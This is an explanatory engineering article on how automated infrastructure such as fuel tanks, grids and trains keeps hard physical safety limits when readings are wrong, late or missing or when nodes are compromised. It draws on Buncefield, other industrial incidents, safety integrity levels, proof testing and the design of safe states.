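# Keeping hard safety limits in autonomous infrastructure when sensors, links or nodes fail

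## How automated infrastructure is controlled, and three ways its information fails

Power grids, chemical plants, waterworks, railways and pipelines run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Much of it shuts valves, opens breakers and stops trains without waiting for a person, in many cases because the work requires more speed or regularity than people can supply. Most of the equipment has hard limits, which are bounds on physical quantities, such as a maximum level, pressure or speed, that no operating goal may override. Software can enforce these limits only as well as its information about the plant allows, and that information can fail.

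Suppose, for example, that a pipeline fills a fuel tank through a valve, and the tank overflows at 10.0 m. While the valve is open, the level rises by 1 mm per second. A gauge measures the level with an error of up to 0.05 m either way. When the level gets too high, equipment automatically shuts the valve, a protective action that engineers call a trip. Detecting the high level and closing the valve take a total of 65 seconds, during which the level rises another 65 mm.

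The safety margin is smaller than it seems from these numbers. When the gauge shows 9.90 m, the true level may be 9.95 m. If the protection starts responding only then, the level will have reached 10.015 m by the time the valve closes, and fuel will already be over the rim.

### One control loop

A control loop joins a physical process to the devices that measure and change it. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the parts in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures some property of the process and sends the result to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats.

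At the tank, the process is the fuel flowing in and the level rising. The gauge is the sensor. It sends its readings to the controller as telemetry, which means the measurements and status reports that equipment sends to whatever controls or supervises it. Software uses the readings and a model of how the plant behaves to calculate a state estimate, its best approximation of the plant's physical condition. The controller compares this estimate with a target level, which the operators have set below 10.0 m, and holds open or shuts the valve, which is the actuator.

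General equations for such a loop appear in Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on faults and attacks in computer-controlled physical systems. For the tank, in steps of one second and with levels in metres, they reduce to three lines:

- L(k+1) = L(k) + 0.001·u(k) + w(k)
- y(k) = L(k) + v(k), where v(k) lies between −0.05 and +0.05
- u(k) = 1 if E(k) is below the target, and 0 otherwise

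Here L is the true level, u is 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is shut, and w stands for small disturbances such as an uneven flow. The gauge reading is y, its error is v, and the state estimate is E. The simplest estimator uses the latest reading unchanged. A better one adds the millimetre that the model predicts to its previous estimate, then moves the result part of the way towards the new reading. This smooths out noise and can maintain the estimate through a short gap in the data. With either estimator, the valve responds to E, even though whether the tank overflows depends on L.

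### The levels above the loop

The controller beside the tank is usually a small industrial computer, with further layers of supervision above it. Engineers commonly sort these layers using the Purdue model. The version below adds the tank but otherwise follows joint guidance on artificial intelligence in operational technology (OT) from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies.

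| Level | What works there | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | The gauge and the valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The computer that opens and shuts the valve |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The control-room screen, with its levels and alarms |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The plan of which tank takes which delivery |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders, stock and accounts |

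According to the same guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5.

A supervisory loop may calculate the set point for a loop nested beneath it, and cycle times run from milliseconds to minutes. Where equipment lies far apart, as on a pipeline or a railway, a central control server collects readings over radio, cable or satellite and sends back new set points. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of polling intervals for each site. With a 60-second interval, the figure on the remote operator's screen can be a minute old, by which time the tank's level has risen 60 mm, more than the gauge's whole error. Local controllers commonly keep running on their own programming between these exchanges.

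A node is any computer in the system that measures, decides, relays or acts, and its authority is what it is technically able to change in the physical system. Authority and information can be in different places. The fuel depot at Buncefield in England, which exploded in December 2005, took deliveries from three pipelines. According to *Buncefield*, the account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulator, supervisors at the site where the fuel escaped controlled only one of the three. Operators elsewhere ran the other two, and the supervisors had no access to the monitoring system that showed whether those lines were running or how fast. To stop those two lines in an emergency, staff had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site, unless a high-level switch on a tank stopped them automatically.

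### Three disturbances

Data are wrong when a reading arrives on time but differs from the true value by more than the instrument's stated error. For the tank, this means a reading more than 0.05 m from the true level. If the gauge sticks at 9.0 m while the tank is filling to a higher target, the controller keeps the valve open and the tank overflows 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) later.

Buncefield failed in much the same way. At 03:05 on 11 December the display for Tank 912 stopped registering the rise, though petrol kept flowing in. Three alarms took their level from that reading, so none sounded. An independent switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it was inoperable because nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the working position. By 05:37 petrol had begun to spill from the roof vents. The vapour exploded just after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people.

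A late reading was right when it was taken but reaches the controller after the controller needed it, and a missing reading never arrives. While the example tank is filling, each second of a reading's age adds a millimetre of possible error. A reading that is 60 seconds old can be 110 mm below the true level, with 60 mm due to its age and 50 mm due to the gauge.

In 2009 a gasoline tank overflowed at the Caribbean Petroleum terminal in Puerto Rico. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the card that should have sent the tank's level to the control room was out of service, so operators recorded levels by hand every hour. The example tank rises 3.6 m in that time. *CSB to investigate Puerto Rico tank farm fire, blast*, an early news report in Oil & Gas Journal, included the board's statement that control room staff were unaware of the emergency as the gasoline rose and overflowed.

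Buncefield was a missed trip, meaning that the safety system failed to act when the limit was threatened. Missing data can also cause a spurious trip, an action taken when the limit is not threatened. *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry, 2008) describes one at a nuclear plant, where a computer on the business network restarted after a software update and reset data on the control system. The safety systems treated the absent values as a drop in the cooling-water reservoirs and shut the plant down.

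The third disturbance is a node that can no longer be trusted because a defect or an intruder may make it depart from its intended program in any way. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. The node may send correct readings for weeks and then a wrong one, or put false time stamps on its data. It may report the valve shut while holding it open, or give the control room one level and the controller another. If the faulty node is the tank's own controller, the tank can overflow even when every measurement is accurate and on time, because the controller may ignore them. *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists*, an October 2025 alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, reports that someone manipulated an automated tank gauge at an oil and gas company and set off false alarms. The alert mentions no overflow, but if outsiders can make a gauge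 sound false alarms, there is little assurance that it will sound one when the danger is real.

The three failures call for different checks. A second, independent gauge can reveal a wrong reading, and a reliable time stamp reveals an old one. Neither check helps much if the node that compares the gauges or checks the time stamp is faulty.

Researchers classify these failures slightly differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates failures of content from failures of timing, and reserves the word Byzantine for failures that different users perceive differently. It classes a frozen output separately, as a halt, because both its content and its timing are incorrect. The Buncefield display fits that class, but this section counts it as wrong data because the screen presented an old level as the current one. Bulusu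 adds a disturbance in which the readings are fine but the model is out of date. This also happened at Buncefield, where the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres per hour shortly before the explosion, without the supervisors' knowledge. The same proportional increase would raise the level in the example tank by about 106 mm during the 65 seconds, instead of the 65 mm the model predicts, so the estimate would be wrong even though no gauge, link or node had failed.

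### The same screen

Suppose the example tank's true level is 9.6 m and rising, but the screen shows 9.0 m and an open valve. The gauge may have stuck at 9.0 m ten minutes ago. The link may have failed then, leaving the last value received on the display. Or a compromised node may have been sending 9.0 m since then. If the controller receives the same figures in all three cases, it has no basis for treating them differently.

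The model can help detect some false readings. While fuel flows in, the level rises 100 mm in 100 seconds. The gauge's error can mask at most that much of the rise, by changing from 50 mm too high to 50 mm too low, so a reading that stays fixed for longer means something is wrong. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging software at Buncefield could raise an alarm on this kind of mismatch, but the depot did not have the feature. The alarm would have shown only that the reading and the model disagreed. The cause might be the gauge, the link or a node, or the pipeline might have stopped pumping. The check also misses a reading that climbs at the right rate from a false starting point, which a badly calibrated gauge will produce as easily as a compromised node.

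### Fault and attack

Accidental faults occur at a rate that engineers can measure, lower by maintenance and use in calculations. The gauge on Tank 912, for example, stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, about once a week. If two protective devices each fail on one demand in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one demand in ten thousand.

An attack has no such rate, and the attacker chooses when it happens. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) points out that a physical system is more vulnerable in some states than in others, so timing becomes a main issue. If the gauge freezes for ten minutes while the example tank is filling at 3 m, the level only reaches 3.6 m and no harm is done. If it freezes for ten minutes starting at 9.5 m, and the target is above 9.5 m, the tank overflows. A random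 freeze will usually happen at a harmless level, but an attacker can wait for a dangerous one. The multiplication also stops being valid, because someone who can reach both devices can disable them together. NIST warns that redundancy, though common in these systems, may not be enough to counter a malicious attack.

Telling a fault from an attack during an incident is hard. In 2000, pumps in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Australia, did not run when needed, alarms went unreported, and the control centre lost contact with pumping stations. The operators first suspected a leak in the pipes. According to Cárdenas and colleagues, they did not consider an attack even after they noticed valves opening without a command. After months of logging, they traced the commands to spoofed controllers, and later to a former employee of the contractor that had installed the system. By then about a million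 litres of sewage had flooded a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel. Attackers can also imitate faults, according to *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023), and a wrong diagnosis may lead operators to a wrong remedy.

The two are still connected. As Avižienis and colleagues define the terms, an outside attack succeeds only where the system already has a vulnerability, and a vulnerability is itself a fault, often one introduced without malice. Access settings at Buncefield let all control-room staff change any parameter of the gauging system, including alarm levels. The investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident, but an attacker can exploit that kind of carelessness.

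### Functional safety and cybersecurity

Two professions, functional safety and cybersecurity, deal with these problems. Functional safety protects people, property and the environment from physical harm by ensuring that the equipment they depend on for safety works correctly. Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity (freedom from unauthorized changes) and availability of information and information systems. A gauge that jams through wear is only a safety problem, and copying the tank's delivery records without permission is only a security breach. Someone who secretly raises an alarm level breaches security and also makes the tank less safe.

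The two aims can conflict. Installing updates promptly and restarting machines is good practice in an office, but the nuclear shutdown described above began with an update and a restart. NIST observes that rebooting a component is usually unacceptable in OT and rules out any security measure that impairs safety. Neglecting security is also dangerous, because a safety calculation that assumes independent random faults no longer holds once an intruder can reach the devices.

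The question is which hard limits an automated system can keep when some of its information is wrong, late or missing, or one of its own computers is untrustworthy, and nobody can yet tell which of these has happened. Keeping the valve shut permanently would protect the tank but make it useless, so an answer has to state how many spurious trips and how much lost production it would cause. It also has to settle whether authority lies with the controller, a separate limiter that can overrule it, or a person. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat the boundary between machine autonomy and human judgement as the central question for critical infrastructure. They would let machines take the actions for which people are physically too slow, and require human approval where a mistake could cause major harm, but some protective actions meet both descriptions.

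## What makes a safety limit hard

The operators of a fuel tank work with four level figures, only one of which is a hard limit. The target is the level at which they want a delivery to stop, and missing it by a few centimetres wastes a little time or storage space. The alarm level is where a person should start to act. The trip setting is the reading at which equipment automatically shuts the valve. The hard limit is the level at which the tank overflows or suffers damage. It depends on how the tank is built, so operators can't change it as they can the other three.

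*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which Britain's Health and Safety Executive published with the fuel industry after the Buncefield explosion, calculates four fuel levels for a tank 20 m high that fills at up to 2.4 m an hour. The hard limit is 19.50 m because the roof floating on the fuel inside the tank would hit a stiffening bar before the fuel reached the rim. The trip is set at 19.42 m, the alarm at 19.22 m and the normal fill level at 19.02 m. Each gap is the distance the fuel can rise in the time allowed for a response, which is two minutes for the trip, five for the alarm and five for the normal end of a delivery.

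### Penalties in an optimiser's objective

Software that plans deliveries often works by optimisation, which means giving every possible plan a score and choosing the best. Its designers can include a limit as a constraint, which rules out every plan that breaks the limit, whatever its score, or as a penalty, which allows those plans but lowers their scores.

Suppose completing a delivery into the example tank saves the £8,000 cost of diverting the pipeline, but the last part of the delivery would take the level past 10.0 m. If the penalty for an overflow is £5,000, the software chooses the plan that overflows because it comes out £3,000 ahead. A penalty of £10,000 prevents this only until a diversion costs more than £10,000. Even £1 million may be too little if the software multiplies the penalty by the probability of an overflow. At an estimated probability of 0.5%, the expected penalty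 is £5,000, and the £8,000 delivery goes ahead. These results follow from the designers' decision to express the limit as a financial penalty, not from a software error.

A larger penalty does not always help. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements in the training of neural networks, and give a small example. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The correct answer is x ≈ 0.52, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87. With a penalty instead of the limit, the task becomes:

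minimise cos x + c·sin x

For any positive c this curve bulges upwards, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0, further below the limit than necessary, and cos x rises to 1. No value of c gives the correct answer. A tank planner with this defect would either overflow the tank or leave it almost empty.

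Ramirez and colleagues also point out that lowering c relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see a change from 0.5 to 0.6. They accept that penalties suit preferences without a clear threshold, which at the tank might include limiting valve wear. They concede that a network can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. Likewise, writing 10.0 m into the tank's planning software as a constraint keeps the plans below 10.0 m, but the fuel may still go higher if the software's model or data are wrong.

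### The quantity and the reading

The limit applies to the actual fuel level. A rule that only keeps the gauge reading below 10.0 m would still be met if the gauge stuck at 9.0 m while petrol ran down the side of the tank.

HSE's *Control systems*, a guide to the instruments on hazardous sites, recommends measuring as directly as possible. Some level gauges measure the pressure beneath the liquid, so a change in density changes the reading even when the level stays the same. On a stirred reactor, measuring the shaft's torque will detect that the blades have come off, but measuring its speed will not. A cooling pump can be running while no water flows. Each indirect measurement tracks the important quantity in normal operation but can stop tracking it during the fault that the protection is meant to catch.

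### The trip setting

A trip setting is a reading, so it has to be far enough below the hard limit to cover everything that can come between that reading and the final level. For the example tank:

- The tank overflows at 10.000 m.
- The gauge may read 0.050 m too low, which leaves 9.950 m.
- The level rises 0.065 m during the 65 seconds that detection and closure take, which leaves 9.885 m.

In general:

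trip setting = H − e − r·t − m

H is the hard limit, e the largest gauge error, r the fastest rate of rise, t the response time and m any extra margin. If m is zero, the fuel reaches exactly the rim in the worst case. HSE mentions two reasons for adding a margin, surges in the level during filling and expansion of the fuel as it warms afterwards. A slow communication link increases t. r has to be the fastest rise the pipeline can cause, because an increase in flow like the one at Buncefield would lower the correct setting from 9.885 m to 9.844 m.

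This protection reduces usable storage space. If the trip's gauge reads 0.05 m too high instead of too low, the trip starts at a true level of 9.835 m and the valve is shut by 9.900 m, leaving the top 10 cm of the tank empty. The controller's target level must be lower still. If the controller uses a second gauge with the same possible error, the true level may be 9.85 m when that gauge reads 9.80 m. The trip's gauge may then read 9.90 m and cause a spurious trip. To prevent this, the target must be below 9.785 m, with a further allowance for the rise while the controller closes its valve.

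Relying on people to respond requires more space below the hard limit. Another tank in the HSE standard has no automatic trip, and its owner allows ten minutes for staff to respond, a cautious figure based on timed exercises. The level rises about 0.4 m in that time. The owner leaves three gaps of that size, so normal filling stops 1.2 m below the hard limit, compared with 0.48 m on the tank with the automatic trip, which fills at almost the same rate.

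### The safe set and the recoverable set

The safe set contains every condition in which the plant is within its hard limits, which for the example tank is every level up to 10.0 m. The recoverable set is smaller and contains only the conditions from which the limiter, here the tank's trip, can still act in time.

With the valve open, the level rises another 65 mm after the limiter starts to respond, so the tank is recoverable only up to a true level of 9.935 m. At 9.96 m, no fuel has spilled and the tank is still in the safe set, but the limiter can no longer prevent an overflow. HSE describes the same boundary in its advice on alarms, where an operator's time to respond ends when the process goes "beyond the point of no return". A level of 9.96 m is harmless if the valve is already shut.

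Whether a plant can recover therefore depends on more than the limited quantity. A train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 400 m to stop from 20 m/s and 900 m from 30 m/s. At 500 m from a red signal, it can stop in time from 20 m/s but not from 30 m/s.

In general, a condition belongs to the recoverable set R if the plant will stay in the safe set from then on, provided the limiter acts at once, under every disturbance the designers have allowed for. While the plant is well inside R, the controller can pursue any operating goal. The limiter must act before the plant leaves R, based only on a gauge reading. If the gauge shows y, the true level is anywhere from y − 0.05 to y + 0.05, and all of those levels must be in R. The highest reading that meets this condition is 9.935 − 0.05 = 9.885 m, the trip setting calculated above. A less accurate gauge, a slower valve or a faster pipeline each lowers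 the setting without changing the hard limit.

### Layers of protection and safety integrity levels

A hard limit allows no exceptions, but the equipment that enforces it sometimes fails. Engineers therefore state the strength of the protection as a probability. They also provide several separate layers of protection, each of which can prevent an accident on its own.

HSE illustrates how an accident might start with a task that an operator performs once a week with a 1% chance of a particular error, which gives 0.52 errors a year. If each error would overfill the tank without intervention, an alarm that fails one time in ten reduces the rate to 0.052 overflows a year, and adding a trip that fails one time in a hundred reduces it to 0.00052, or one overflow in about 1,900 years.

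This multiplication again requires the layers to be independent, and HSE is strict about that. An alarm layer includes a sensor, a device that sounds or displays the alarm, an operator, and a valve or other means of stopping the flow. None of these may be part of another layer or of the fault that started the event. If an operator's error started it, the simplest assumption is that the same person will also fail to respond to the alarm. In the example above, the alarm would then add no protection unless somebody else responded to it, and without it the interval would fall from 1,900 years to 190.

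Even with an independent alarm, the normal assumption is at least one failure in ten, because the operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out in time. HSE considers one failure in a hundred achievable with exceptional care in design and training.

Automatic protection can do better. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries, define four safety integrity levels (SILs):

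| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, such as the tank's trip. HSE sets SIL 1 as the minimum for overfill protection on large petrol tanks. An ordinary control system has no SIL, and HSE does not let a company claim that such a system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once every 11 years.

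A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. In an illustration with invented failure rates, HSE adds 0.00303 for the sensor, 0.00071 for the logic and 0.00003 for the valve, for a total of about 0.0038, which is within the SIL 2 band. To achieve the level, a system must also meet the standards' restrictions on hardware design and their requirements for controls on specification, software, maintenance and change, because random failure rates do not account for mistakes in the specification.

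To some extent, choosing SIL 1 over SIL 3 also puts a price on an overflow, since British law requires companies to reduce risk only as far as is reasonably practicable. But people make that choice once, at the design stage, and a regulator can inspect it. An optimiser with a penalty repeats the trade-off at every delivery, using that day's prices.

### Proof testing

A trip may not be needed for years, and a fault can develop in that time without any sign. A proof test is a periodic check for such hidden faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the probability of failure grows until a test reveals the fault and somebody repairs it.

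Suppose undetected dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ a year. At a time t after a good test, the probability that the device has failed is about λt. It climbs from zero to λT by the time of the next test, where T is the test interval, so the average is half of that:

average probability of failure ≈ λT/2

For a trip with a λ of 0.02 a year, testing once a year gives an average probability of failure on demand of 0.01, the best in the SIL 1 band. Testing the same components every ten years gives 0.1, which is too high for any SIL. The formula is an approximation for small probabilities (the exact average over ten years is 0.094). It also assumes that repairs are quick and that tests find every dangerous fault.

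Real tests often miss some dangerous faults. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve that has 0.016 dangerous faults a year and gets a full test only every four years, when the plant shuts down. Its average probability of failure is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can reveal a sticking valve but not one that fails to close fully, lowers this to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would lower it only to 0.014, because the remaining faults stay hidden until the shutdown. Some parts can't be tested at all, and HSE gives the example of explosion-suppression canisters, which a test would destroy.

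### Buncefield

The formula also assumes that a test leaves the device in working order. At Buncefield in 2005, a test could disable it. According to the official investigation by the COMAH Competent Authority, the high-level switch on Tank 912 was designed to trigger a shutdown when a floating lid on the fuel lifted a weight. To test the switch, a technician could raise a lever that had the same effect. The lever also had a lower position, intended for tanks where the switch guards against a low level. On Tank 912, that position only disabled the switch.

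The missing padlock should have held the lever between the two positions, but the contractor's staff apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering. After each periodic test, the lever stayed unsecured, either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The test could therefore show that the alarm circuit worked and still leave the switch unable to respond to fuel. HSE asks for test procedures that explain how to return a sensor to service and verify that this has been done. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping, which is a better remedy than a procedure because it doesn't rely on staff remembering to secure the lever.

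The gauge was in poor condition too. When it stuck, supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. Nobody recorded these failures in the defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. One supervisor had asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. The control-room screen also had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it, and some supervisors did not know this.

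The Buncefield tank was supposed to have a gauge, three alarms, an independent switch and a stop button. In a layer calculation, the alarms get no credit because they depended on the gauge. The switch had a probability of failure close to one, and the stop button did not exist. The site therefore depended on a gauge that failed about once a week, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

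The board that investigated the Buncefield explosion recommended an automatic shut-off "fully independent of the tank gauging system", according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*. The board also wanted the receiving site to be able to stop a transfer without relying on a remote operator or a communication link.

### When the limit is wrong

A fixed limit can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. Without the internal floating roof, the 20 m tank in the HSE standard has a hard limit of 20.00 m and a trip setting of 19.92 m. If the owner installs the roof but doesn't change the trip setting, the roof will strike the bar at 19.50 m, before the trip acts.

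The controller should not be allowed to revise the limit from experience. A higher limit would allow larger deliveries, so the same incentive that could lead the software to overfill the tank could also lead it to raise the limit. The usual solution is change control, in which competent people assess a proposed change, authorise it and then verify that the protection still works. Buncefield's safety report required this for critical equipment, but nobody did it when the contractor replaced the switch on Tank 912 in July 2004. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, such a review would normally have considered whether the new switch needed different test procedures, which might have drawn attention to the padlock.

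Maintenance sometimes requires a bypass, a temporary override of the protection. HSE advises against any override while a tank is filling. An unavoidable override needs a risk assessment, an authorised signature, a time limit, a handover at each shift change and an audit. Staff may override an input, such as a faulty sensor, but never the output that closes the valve.

The time limit matters because a bypassed trip is certain to fail. Four days of bypass a year add about 0.011 (4/365) to the average probability of failure, which more than doubles the 0.01 of the yearly tested trip. The bypass adds no risk of overfilling if no fuel flows in during those days. At Buncefield, the trips on two tanks were in effect bypassed with no time limit. Tank 912 stayed in use for about three months in 2004 after staff knew that its previous switch had failed, and Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, ran without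 a working switch for at least nine months.

### When two limits conflict

Keeping one hard limit can threaten another. A valve that shuts quickly protects the tank, but the sudden stop sends a pressure surge back along the pipeline, and HSE warns in particular about the flexible hoses between ship and shore. In the example tank, closing the valve 30 seconds more slowly reduces the surge but lets the level rise another 30 mm. Lowering the trip setting from 9.885 m to 9.855 m allows for that rise, so the slower valve protects both the tank and the pipe.

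More generally, there must be a single action that keeps both limits. It is not enough for the plant to be recoverable with respect to each one separately. Designers can often ensure that such an action exists by adding margin, as with the slower valve. Where they cannot, they need to decide in advance which limit takes priority. Otherwise the controller has to trade one off against the other during the emergency, and both limits become penalties again.

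The 2005 fire at Buncefield posed this kind of conflict. Water and foam brought it under control but carried pollutants into the chalk aquifer below the site. The COMAH Competent Authority holds that measures to protect the environment should not conflict with measures to protect human health. It asks operators to compare, before any fire starts, the consequences of extinguishing it with those of letting it burn. Such a ranking covers only emergencies that somebody has foreseen. The risk assessments at Buncefield had not considered a fire in more than one tank, and the fire engulfed more than 20.

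## What counts as a safe state

A trip keeps a hard limit by moving equipment into a safe state, a condition that the equipment can reach and hold without breaking the limit. The example tank is in a safe state when its inlet valve is shut, because the level then stays constant indefinitely without further action by a person or computer. Other infrastructure may have no safe state within reach, or may have one that shifts the danger to someone else.

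### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degraded operation

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a safe state, which usually means it stops operating. A fail-operational system keeps operating fully after a fault, typically because a spare part takes over. In degraded operation, the system continues with less speed, output or functionality. One system can combine these, for example by continuing at full performance after one fault and stopping after the next.

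Whether a component is fail-safe depends on the process around it. The tank's valve is fail-safe if a spring shuts it when the power goes off. An identical valve on the cooling-water line of a chemical reactor would be dangerous, because every power cut would also stop the cooling. There the spring should open the valve.

On many trains, air pressure in a pipe along the carriages keeps the brakes off, so the brakes come on if a hose bursts. A stationary train is usually safe, but at the braking rate of 0.5 m/s² used earlier, a train travelling at 20 m/s takes 40 seconds to stop. Where the train stops also matters. If a carriage catches fire in a long tunnel, passengers may be safer if the train continues to the next station.

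An aircraft in flight can't stop. Its nearest safe state is on a runway that may be an hour or more away, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational for that long. An individual engine doesn't have to be, because a twin-engined airliner can reach an airport on the other.

In a hospital, a circuit breaker that trips when insulation fails protects people from electric shock, but it may also switch off a ventilator. Many operating theatres therefore have an isolated power supply. A first insulation fault on this supply triggers an alarm but leaves the power on, so staff can finish the operation before looking for the fault.

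A safe state is even harder to define for a power grid. Each generator's safe state is to disconnect, but the grid as a whole has to match supply to demand at every moment, and if all its generators disconnect, it blacks out. The grid's degraded mode is load shedding, in which automatic equipment cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

### De-energise-to-trip

Engineers often design a trip so that the equipment needs power to keep working and stops when the power is removed. They call this de-energise-to-trip. At the tank, an electric actuator holds the valve open against its spring. The trip cuts the current, and the spring closes the valve.

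In a de-energise-to-trip system, a severed cable, a blown fuse, a loose terminal or a dead power supply has the same effect as a trip command, so nobody has to foresee or diagnose the fault. In an energise-to-trip system, a severed cable would leave the valve open and disable the trip, and the fault might go unnoticed until the next proof test. A watchdog timer extends the de-energise-to-trip principle to computers. The controller sends regular pulses to the timer, which cuts the power if they stop.

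The method works only for faults that cut the power. A jammed valve, a relay with welded contacts and a gauge stuck at 9.0 m all leave the current flowing. Margetts (1987), writing about chemical plants, warned that programmable controllers fail unpredictably and that designers cannot always guarantee the outputs will go to a known safe state. A crashed program can leave an output switched on, and a program stuck in a loop may still send pulses to its watchdog.

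The arrangement also means that every brief power cut causes a stop. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves, unless the designers can justify them. If the tank's valve reopened whenever power returned, intermittent power could restart a delivery that the trip had just stopped.

### "When in doubt, shut down"

De-energise-to-trip is one application of a broader argument. A stuck gauge, a dead link and a compromised node can all produce the same screen, and shutting down deals with all three without anyone having to tell them apart, provided that the faulty node can't prevent it. The argument has four premises:

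1. The equipment can reach a safe state from its present condition.
2. It can stay there for as long as the doubt lasts.
3. Stopping harms nobody else.
4. Stops are rare enough to tolerate.

The first premise doesn't hold for the aircraft, or for some chemical reactions, which continue after the power goes off. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as isolating a plant or removing its power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that inhibits the reaction. Active protection needs working pumps, water and electricity during the emergency, so HSE counts those utilities as part of the safety system. The safe states equipment can reach also change from minute to minute. Designers of automated vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should enter when it can't complete a trip. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022)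 published a proposal to separate the "attainable" condition, which a vehicle can achieve under its current constraints, from the "expected" one. For example, a car that has lost its steering may be able to stop in its lane but not reach the hard shoulder.

A system may be able to reach a safe state but not stay in it. A hospital running on batteries, for example, is safe only until they run out. A nuclear reactor still generates about 6% of its full heat output immediately after shutdown, and this heat declines slowly over days, so stopping the chain reaction is safe only while something removes the heat.

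The third premise fails when other people depend on the equipment or have to get past it. A driverless taxi that stops in the road, as robotaxis did in December 2025, may protect its passengers but block an ambulance. Closing the tank's valve is harmless only if the pipeline can send its fuel elsewhere or stop pumping.

Every extra sensor or check that can stop a machine can also cause spurious trips. If these happen too often, staff have a reason to bypass the protection. But even rare stops can be intolerable if the machines all stop at once.

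### Ten thousand correct trips

Suppose 10,000 solar units of 100 kW each supply a grid, for a total of 1 GW. Each unit correctly trips once a year to protect itself from an abnormal voltage, and reconnects after five minutes.

If the trips come at unrelated times, an average of 10,000 × 5 / 525,600 units are off at any moment, since a year has 525,600 minutes. That is about 0.1 units, or 10 kW. If one disturbance trips every unit, the grid loses the whole 1 GW at once. In both cases, the energy lost over the year is about 83 MWh, and each unit's log contains a single, justified trip.

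Grid operators typically hold enough reserve to replace their largest single source. With 600 MW of reserve, this grid would be 400 MW short, even though no unit larger than 100 kW had tripped. Testing any one unit would not have revealed the problem. Every unit worked as designed, so this is not a common-cause failure in the usual sense.

Large conventional generators can do the same. After a series of voltage dips in Australia on 13 February 2024, the fuel supply tripped at the Loy Yang A coal station and all four units reduced their output to zero over 45 seconds. According to WattClarity's *Final incident report on the power system incident of 13th February 2024*, the market operator concluded that the response was undesirable but complied with the station's performance standards.

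### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016 a wildfire in the Cajon Pass, in southern California, burned towards a corridor of high-voltage lines and caused 15 short circuits in a day. One of them, at 11:45, led to the loss of 1,178 MW of solar generation. This account comes from the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. The solar plants stopped because of their inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current. The fault itself did not disconnect any plant, and the line's protection cleared it in about 42 milliseconds.

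About 700 MW tripped because inverters calculated that the grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, had dropped below 57 Hz. In fact it never went below 59.867 Hz. A short circuit can abruptly shift the voltage wave, and a calculation based on a very short stretch of the wave converts the shift into a false frequency. If the wave slips back by 20 degrees, for example, a measurement lasting one normal cycle covers 340 degrees instead of 360, and the result is:

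60 × 340/360 ≈ 56.7 Hz

The inverters' settings made them trip within 10 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle.

Another 450 MW or so went into momentary cessation, a mode in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is abnormal, in this case below 90% of its nominal value. These inverters took about two minutes to return to their earlier output. Roughly 100 MW more tripped on excess direct current, for reasons that the manufacturers had not yet found. (The three figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total.)

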